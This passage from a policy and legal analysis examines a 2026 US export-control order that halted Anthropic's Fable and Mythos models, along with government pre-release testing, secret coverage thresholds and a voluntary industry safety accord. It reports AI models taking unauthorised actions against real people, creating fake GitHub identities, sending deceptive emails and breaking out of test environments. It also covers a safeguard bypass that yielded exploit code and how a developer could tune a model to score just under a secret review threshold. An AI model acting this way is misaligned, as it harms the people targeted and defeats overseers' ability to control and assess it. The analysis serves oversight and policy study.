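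On Thursday 11 June Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, told the administration that its researchers had found such a bypass. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it but stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called officials.

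Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without giving details. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the letter set the 90-minute limit, but more than four hours passed between the letter and the shutdown, so Axios's sequence fits better.

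Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign staff. He did not formally order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that when Amodei realised this and rang Lutnick that night, Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the restriction applied "until further notice" and carried criminal and civil penalties, and that Lutnick gave no basis for it.

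### How an "is informed" letter works

Export controls normally work through published lists of goods and technologies that need a licence. In an "is informed" letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, instead privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The requirement binds immediately. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, but the department had never before sent one that covered every foreign national.

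The bureau needs little evidence to act. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a letter if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither sets a standard of proof or requires a hearing, and the bureau does not have to show the company its evidence.

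Commerce also does not have to persuade other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the rules required none, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, so Commerce needed fewer approvals to stop all foreign access to the two models than it would normally need to restore access for one customer.

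The letter's legal basis was questionable. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. This could plausibly cover a foreign Anthropic engineer who handles the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, but an ordinary user sees only the model's answers. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence of the letter, that a rival could learn to copy a model by querying it heavily, but doubts that this is enough. The same regulations don't treat giving a foreigner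 a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government and called the authority "plausible". He suggested that Commerce might treat a model's outputs as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for a cyberattack. Even so, a ban on all access would depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked, which was the fact in dispute.

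A court might never have reached that fact. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted most of what Commerce does under the law from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people usually use to challenge an agency's decision in court as arbitrary. But in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the Ninth Circuit read a similar exemption in an earlier export law as still allowing claims that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded their statutory powers. Anthropic could therefore have argued that access is not an export, or that the order was retaliation for protected speech. Arguing only that Commerce had misjudged the danger would have been much harder. The export regulations also allow appeals against many of the bureau's actions, but these go to the under secretary who heads the bureau. Even if that route covered the letter, Kessler would have been reviewing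 a decision that his own superior had signed.

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, while Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued. On 23 June, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, which ended most of what Legion wanted the court to stop.

### The bypass and the dispute over its severity

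The government said it acted because someone had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another source told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access or started on a fix instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

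A reasonable safety argument supports this. Anthropic had said that the underlying model was dangerous in the wrong hands, and it considered a public version acceptable mainly because of the classifiers. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argued that, if people could easily get past the classifiers, Fable might pose a foreseeable risk of the kind that would prompt governments to intervene if it came from another technology. Officials who see one bypass cannot know that evening how many others exist.

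Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous. Amazon's researchers had used it to get Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. Nobody had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The company also argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow bypass, so applying the government's standard evenly would halt almost all new releases.

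Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a security firm, and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. An administration official said other companies were treated differently because their models did not reach the level of Mythos. That justifies closer attention to Anthropic, but it doesn't answer the objection about this bypass, because weaker models could do everything the researchers had shown.

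The order may have had a second reason. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials suspected an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos. This would explain the letter better than the bypass does. A flaw in Fable's safeguards does not justify withdrawing Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected partners, but a leak of Mythos to China would be a standard export-control concern. However, Lutnick's letter did not mention the suspected access, and the government has published nothing to support the claim.

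### Restoring access

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they worked with Commerce, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and several White House offices. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company arrived expecting to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate and required more.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he told the company that it no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable returned to users around the world the next day. The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

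The main technical change was a new classifier, which by Anthropic's figures blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The same trade-off between missed stops and false stops therefore arises within the product, and part of the burden of settling the dispute falls on programmers whose ordinary requests now fail.

CAISI's verdict on the safeguards is known only secondhand. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official's account that the first fixes were inadequate is compatible with this, since a safeguard can be strong overall and still have a flaw that needs fixing. But if CAISI thought that highly of the *old* safeguards, withdrawing the model from everyone is harder to justify. A published test report would show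 which tasks CAISI tried and what standard the first fixes had failed to meet.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised early access for government testers, staff to work beside them and computing power for joint research. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

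Commerce therefore removed the restriction but kept the power to restrict models. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit their models if they don't follow the voluntary testing pathway in the president's June order. Developers will presumably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer.

Negotiation took about as long as the fastest court relief in the Pentagon dispute, an injunction Judge Lin issued 17 days after Anthropic sued. The outcome shows that officials can reverse a stop without an appeal or an expiry date, even when reversing it is awkward for them. But these officials were under pressure from security experts and from allies who had lost access, and they risked shaking confidence in American AI. A smaller company with fewer important customers might have waited much longer. Anthropic also had to make concessions to get its models back,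 which a company that wins an appeal does not have to do.

### The standard stop-work clause

The federal government already has a routine way to stop a company's work at short notice. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, has a standard clause for this. FAR's *Stop-Work Order* (1989) lets a contracting officer halt all or part of a contract.

| | Commerce letter of 12 June | Stop-work clause |
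|---|---|---|
| Duration | "until further notice" | up to 90 days, longer only if the contractor agrees |
| If officials do nothing | the stop continues | the contractor resumes work |
| Decision that officials must make | none | cancel the order or terminate the work |
| Cost of the stop | falls on the company and its customers | government adjusts the price or schedule, or pays reasonable costs on termination |
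| Ground for stopping | "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use | none required |

Surprisingly, as the last row shows, a contracting officer needs no evidence, so on this point the clause protects the company less than export law does. But the clause discourages careless stops in other ways. The government must pay for the delay if the contractor shows that the stop raised its costs or lengthened the work, and files a claim within 30 days of the stop ending. Work also restarts if the officer takes no further action by a deadline. FAR guidance adds that the officer should discuss the order with the contractor promptly and modify it if necessary.

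Commerce could not have borrowed these terms unchanged. It was restricting a commercial product, so there was no contract price to adjust, and a 90-day limit would have made no difference to a stop that ended after 18 days. A limit for AI models would have to run for days or weeks. The rule that a stop can be extended only with the contractor's agreement would also be dangerous, since a company with an unsafe model could refuse and put it back online. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent body to decide whether to extend emergency stops, which would avoid this problem. The clause's default seems worth copying. Officials who want a stop to last must act again before the deadline, whereas under the June letter Anthropic had to persuade them to end it.

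### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Judging by the largest study of the subject, the June order was rare. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) examined the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. He used 80 incidents to develop his coding rules and applied them to the other 1,400. He then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

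Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each coded every incident without access to the other's answers. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure he had fixed beforehand and judged the hardest cases himself.

In 972 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 break down as follows.

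| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| Decision by a private organisation, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| Order from an agency or executive | 58 | 24% |
| Court order | 41 | 17% |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| Automatic technical cut-off | 32 | 13% |

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. Of the 972 that nobody stopped, 340 involved a stop that was available but unused, which is further evidence that stop powers alone are not enough. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, with technology missing in 30 of 35 such cases. People still stopped agentic systems more often, in 32% of incidents compared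 with 18% for non-agentic ones.

Companies and platforms made nearly half of the stops without an order from a court or agency. This is weak evidence against the need for public stop powers, because many of those decisions required little sacrifice. Microsoft, for example, had strong commercial reasons to withdraw its chatbot Tay, and did so within a day of its starting to post racist messages. The study did not record whether the people who could have stopped a system had strong reasons not to, so it can't show how often companies act under stress.

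Perez reports weaknesses in the coding. Before he resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of cases, and on feasibility in only 60%. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, were 0.46 and 0.32, although kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category. Agreement between the models also didn't guarantee a correct answer, as Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed 5 of them. He has no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps, which depends heavily on his decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal problems.

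Perez's definition of a "stop" is also hard to apply. He excludes withdrawals made after the harm is complete, so he does not count a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots within days of one hitting a child. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after a car had killed a pedestrian. Classifying such cases differently could change the 80% figure, though probably not enough to make stops common.

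The database's most important limitation for judging the June order is that it collects harms, so it contains many cases where people failed to stop a harmful system and hardly any where they stopped a safe one. A safe system that officials wrongly halted would cause no AI harm, so it normally wouldn't be included. The study supports the view that people often fail to stop harmful systems, but it doesn't show how often they stop harmless ones or whether more stop powers would do more good than damage.

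Perez also surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies, and found binding requirements to stop, or to be able to stop, in only seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU's, Vietnam's and one of Korea's provide for halting a system in operation. The United States has no AI law that lets an official do so. A bill introduced in July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but Congress has not passed it.

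The survey excludes export controls because Congress did not write them for AI, so the count of seven understates what governments can do. Officials who lack a stop power written for AI may use one from another field of law. In that case only the other field's protections apply, and export law has few.

### False stop, justified stop or undecidable

The answer depends partly on whether one judges the decision by what officials knew on 12 June or by what people learned later. That evening officials had a warning from a credible company, and the model's own developer considered its abilities dangerous but would not pause it. On those facts, a stop of a few days to run tests could be reasonable even if the tests then found nothing. The blogger thezvi takes a similar position in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The post denies that there was any real bypass and calls the affair about as stupid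 as it could have been, but it also says that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked and that the White House needs an emergency power to demand it.

Later evidence suggests that the order was a false stop. Weaker models reproduced everything in Amazon's report, independent experts found the threat overstated, and CAISI apparently thought well of the safeguards in place when the order came. Most of this reached the public through Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake. But the claim about weaker models is easy to check, and the government has not published a rebuttal. Officials could have checked it within days, so the order is harder to defend the longer it lasted.

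The breadth of the order is even harder to defend. It barred foreign researchers at Anthropic from the models they might have needed to repair, as Rozenshtein warned at the time, and it took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to defend their networks. Nothing on the public record explains that part unless the report about China was right.

Public evidence cannot settle whether Fable was dangerous. Amazon's researchers had shown that the technique worked on easy tasks, but it is unclear whether it would also have unlocked the hard tasks that only a Mythos-level model can do. An evaluator could find out by testing the technique on the original Fable with a set of hard tasks and comparing the results with those of weaker models and Mythos 5. CAISI and the NSA may already have done this. If so, a reviewer with security clearance could read the results and publish a conclusion without revealing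 the method, but no rule requires anyone to commission that review.

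## Government testing before release and the secret threshold

CAISI could test Fable 5's safeguards only because Anthropic had agreed. No federal law requires developers to show the government a model before release, so US testing began with voluntary agreements. President Trump issued an executive order in June 2026, and in August the White House completed a framework, which it has not made public. Officials now have access to more companies' models than they did in 2024, but outsiders learn less about the officials' findings.

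### Agreements with five developers

The US AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed the first two agreements in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Trump administration turned the institute into CAISI in 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to reflect its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

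Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains that developers may give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers want these versions because a refusal doesn't reveal whether the model could have carried out the request. The results show what someone who stole the model could do with it, but not how well the public version's safeguards work, so testers need both versions. Developers apparently choose whether to supply the versions with weaker safeguards. CAISI has access but no audit right, since nothing public suggests that it could enforce a request a developer disliked.

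The 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting of test results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute and its British counterpart still published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the new executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

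Public descriptions of the agreements do not specify who owns the findings or how either side may leave. If the company owned the results, testers who found something alarming might need its consent before warning anyone outside government. If the government owned them, it could classify them and so prevent the company from quoting a favourable result in its own defence. Leaving is probably easy legally, because a memorandum of understanding usually records intentions that no court will enforce, but a company that wanted to stop sending models would worry more about the government's other powers.

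### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce sent its letter about Fable and Mythos. An early draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and companies pushed for 14, CGTN reported. The text in Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) settles on 30 and lays out a voluntary sequence:

1. A developer asks whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, under a classified process for measuring the model's cyber capabilities.
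2. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Trump set no interval between the release to partners and the public launch. The 30 days also limit only the government's early access, and the order contains no procedure for handling a serious danger that testers find on day 29.

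Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit is weaker than it seems, because another clause preserves every authority that agencies hold under other laws. Commerce used one of those authorities against Anthropic that same month, imposing a licence requirement on two models already in use. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), a client briefing from the accounting firm, judged that mandatory preclearance would probably need legislation, but officials came close to it for individual models without new legislation.

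The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that volunteers cannot use it to hold officials to the 30-day limit or to a favourable test result. By Anthropic's account, officials had explicitly approved Fable's release, and three days later the company had to withdraw it.

Critics who say the order is too weak also have a point. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme will miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, welcomed the order but told reporters that the government needs the power to block releases that pose an unacceptable national security risk.

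### The GPT-5.6 delay

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of its new model, GPT-5.6. Perez writes that OpenAI complied under protest and at first let only approved customers use the model. After working closely with the government, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, who had defended the government's handling of Fable, now warned that limiting access to the best American models would undercut Trump's strategy for the AI race.

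OpenAI supported government testing in principle. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that the company had called earlier that month for mandatory pre-release tests by CAISI and for independent audits. Officials asked for this delay before the order's 1 August deadline for them to write a standard. Perez concludes that the delay rested on the older voluntary agreements. Press reports attributed the request to cybersecurity concerns. Without a published test result, outsiders can't tell whether the delayed model was dangerous.

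OpenAI could legally have refused, but how free it was to do so in practice depends on what it expected to happen next. When the request came, Fable was still offline under an order with no end date. Suppose that refusing might have led to a similar order lasting 18 days, as Fable's did, while complying meant a 14-day delay. Counting only the days lost, OpenAI would do better to refuse unless it put the chance of an order above 78%. But an imposed stop probably does a company more harm per day, because it comes with legal penalties and can take a product away from people who already rely on it. If each day of an imposed stop did three times as much harm, complying would be the better choice once the chance of an order passed 26%. The weights are illustrative, and OpenAI could not know in June that the Fable order would end after 18 days. Even so, a company can have reason to comply when officials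 have made no threat and probably wouldn't impose an order.

On the other side, Google's head of public affairs praised the executive order, and companies may want a government test for their own protection. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that Meta had still not signed a testing agreement in late June, when the White House was publicly urging it to. No penalty for Meta has come to light. Joining the programme therefore seems to have been more voluntary than agreeing to hold back a particular model. On 12 June, according to officials, Anthropic turned down a request to hold back a model and received a binding order the same afternoon.

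In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the result "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications", which seems about right. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, asks whether officials might use early access to extract concessions from developers. Such bargaining would be hard to review because courts generally review agency decisions that have legal consequences, and a request has none. A company that complies has nothing to appeal, and one that refuses must wait for an order before it can sue. A formal order with stated grounds and an end date would have placed more legal restrictions on OpenAI, but the company could have challenged it.

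### The framework of August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the framework with companies the next day, but only companies taking part in it will get the details. The order does not classify the framework, but a White House official said this did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" it.

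Outsiders know about its terms only from unnamed people familiar with the meetings, whose accounts appear mainly in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

- **Models covered:** closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. The framework clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
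- **Open models:** excluded. These are models whose weights anyone can download.
- **Timing:** up to 30 days before release, with models as close to their final form as possible.
- **Security:** storage in high-security environments, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access.
- **Reviewers:** officials from several parts of the administration, with no single office in charge.

Testing nearly finished models makes the results more relevant, because an early version can behave differently from the product. But it also reveals faults when the company has the most to lose from a delay and the least time to fix them. The review is also spread across offices. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, but the reported terms do not show who weighs the evidence after that, or whom a developer should approach if two offices disagree.

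Nolan thinks the limits on employees' access would apply to the developer's own staff, though the reported wording could also refer to government employees. If Nolan is right, the framework would cover companies' internal use of powerful models before release, a risk that many proposals miss.

Excluding open models is odd on safety grounds. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that, Nolan reports, worry Washington most. Some American developers of open models complain that the exclusion will lead customers to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

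The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Firms that officials did not brief may therefore have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out this problem before the August meeting.

### The case for a secret threshold

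Some of this secrecy is easier to defend than the rest.

| What outsiders cannot see | Status | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | classified | strong, since they could help attackers or reveal software flaws known to the NSA |
| Threshold for coverage | classified, shared with developers "as appropriate" | moderate, since a developer could tune a model to score just below it |
| Procedures in the framework | unclassified but unpublished | weak, since deadlines and decision-makers tell an attacker little |
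| List of trusted partners | undisclosed | mixed, since it could guide attackers but could also expose favouritism |
| CAISI's new test reports | on hold | strong for technical details, weak for overall conclusions |

A developer that knew the threshold could train its model to score slightly below it on the relevant tasks, avoid review and restore the ability later. Secrecy gives only partial protection against this. Under the order, a developer can ask about each model it is working on, and the answers for a series of increasingly capable models would gradually show it roughly where the threshold is. A small company that has never submitted a model would learn nothing this way, but it also has the least reason to exploit the threshold.

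Other regulators publish more. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that federal reviews of drugs, vehicles and environmental permits involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can eventually examine. The comparison is imperfect because a published set of hacking tasks might help someone attack a hospital, a risk that a rule for judging a heart drug doesn't carry. That risk justifies keeping the tasks secret, but not concealing who makes the decision or how long it may take.

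A company that can't see the standard can't check whether the testers applied it correctly. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50% on 100 independent tasks of equal difficulty, and a model's true success rate is 45%. The model would reach the threshold by luck about 18% of the time. With 400 tasks, that would fall to less than 3%. A developer told only that its model is "covered" would not know how many tasks the test had, so it could not judge whether to ask for another test. It also could not tell whether the testers had used the right version of the model, or whether a rival with the same score had escaped review. If the model had a problem, the developer would have to guess how to fix it.

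### Review by people who can see the standard

Company staff with security clearance could check the tasks, the scoring and the version tested, and they would know the model better than any outsider. But they could not explain a classified objection to executives without clearance, who would have to decide whether to postpone the launch. The government can also withdraw staff members' clearances, which gives them a reason not to press it too hard. Smaller developers may have no cleared staff.

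Cleared reviewers from outside both the company and the agency would be more independent, especially if they could reverse a decision or order a new test. The United States already has a secret court that reviews surveillance. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has called in a memo for independent assessment under the order and for published criteria for choosing trusted partners. A review panel would have to work within days because the window lasts only 30 days. It would also need a way to take up cases itself, since no company will appeal a finding that its dangerous model falls below the threshold.

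An inspector general could look for both kinds of error. Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal agencies who can examine classified files and report to Congress, and the NSA has one. The inspector could review a year's decisions to check whether similar models were treated alike. However, inspectors general cannot reverse an agency's decision, and a report on last year's models would help future applicants more than the company that complained. Their independence is also insecure, as Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

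Public summaries would be the easiest remedy. For each model, the government could state how long the review took, what general kind of risk it examined and whether the developer made changes, without revealing any of the test tasks. A summary could not reverse a decision, but it would let Congress and rival companies notice when similar cases ended differently. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to run the whole process so that people can see and question it. Civilian control would make publication more likely, though the agency would still need the NSA's secret knowledge of cyberattacks and would face some of the same restrictions.

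### Britain's published findings

Britain's AI Security Institute gives some idea of how much a government tester can publish. Nolan reports that during its tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, and that its researchers did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets.

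The findings reflected badly on two leading companies and on the institute, which had given the models internet access and turned off key cyber safeguards for the tests. The institute still published them, about two months after American officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its reports. This is modest evidence that a tester can disclose embarrassing facts without an outside body forcing it to. The results do not show that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 too early, because the public version had safeguards that the institute had turned off.

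The institute also has an easier job than the NSA. It reports what models can do but does not decide which ones must be reviewed, so it has no threshold to protect from gaming. It does have dangerous test material, so it publishes its general testing software, Inspect, but keeps sensitive tasks private. American agencies could make the same separation.

The institute's access, however, is much like CAISI's. It has relied on companies' voluntary cooperation since it began work in 2023, and the detailed terms do not appear to be public. A company that disliked the July findings could send its next model later, or with the safeguards still on.

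## The White House Accord and the question of who pays the auditor

British and American government testers can examine a company's models only because the company lets them. The White House tried a different approach on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind.) The companies promised to hire independent auditors, but each company chooses its auditor, pays the bill and decides what the auditor examines. An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much a similar arrangement can corrupt auditors' reports.

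### What the six companies signed

The accord consists of one page of text and one page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI and Amazon had reported the bypass that led to the Fable shutdown.

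Companies that train and deploy frontier models should, under the accord, set up four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
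3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The wording on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had broken out of their test environments. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them either way.

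Large companies organise their financial controls in a similar way, with internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee that hears from both. In finance, though, the law supports each part. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about as much for consulting as for auditing before it collapsed in 2001. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made board audit committees responsible for hiring and paying the auditor and stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Companies still pay their auditors, but the Act also created a public board that inspects audit firms and can punish them. The accord has the same layers but none of these protections.

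### The task force and its dates

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is its chair. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who wrote the risk memo against Anthropic in March.

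The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started a 120-day window, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

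Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A company might hesitate to report its problems early to an official who had recently called a rival a security risk while negotiating with it. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, but participants at the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules that would let them act on that warning.

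On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. It will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The last commitment is looser, because each company only "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

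Companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will check. This could be useful if auditors help to reveal weak standards early, but an auditor who helps to write a standard will later have to judge its own work. Companies also have only four weeks to find an auditor, so they will probably turn to firms they already know. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

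### What a signatory could leave undone

Suppose a company does the least it can. On 31 December it hires a consultancy that helped design its safety controls and asks it to check one of them, such as the limits on who can log in to the computers that store the model. The consultancy never finishes its report, and the board committee meets once. The company would arguably have kept its promises, because the accord does not specify the auditor's qualifications, the scope of the audit or a completion date.

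The accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to companies to police themselves. Existing law might still have some effect, since the FTC can sue companies for deceiving customers. A company that advertised an independent audit it had never had might face a case, and because Ferguson is on the task force, the agency will know what each company promised. Companies preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was, can also be liable for misleading investors. Both routes depend on a false statement, so a company that openly dropped its audit would be much harder to sue.

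The accord gives nobody outside a company a stop power. An auditor who finds that a model can evade its controls reports this to the board committee, whose members answer to shareholders and may have approved the product. If the committee rejects a serious finding, the auditor could need to appeal but has nobody else to take the finding to, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid the auditor from warning the public.

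The lack of an expiry date may do less harm, since a voluntary pledge gives the government no power that needs to end. But a renewal date would force each company to say publicly whether it still accepts the commitments, instead of letting them lapse unannounced.

### The argument over a weak agreement

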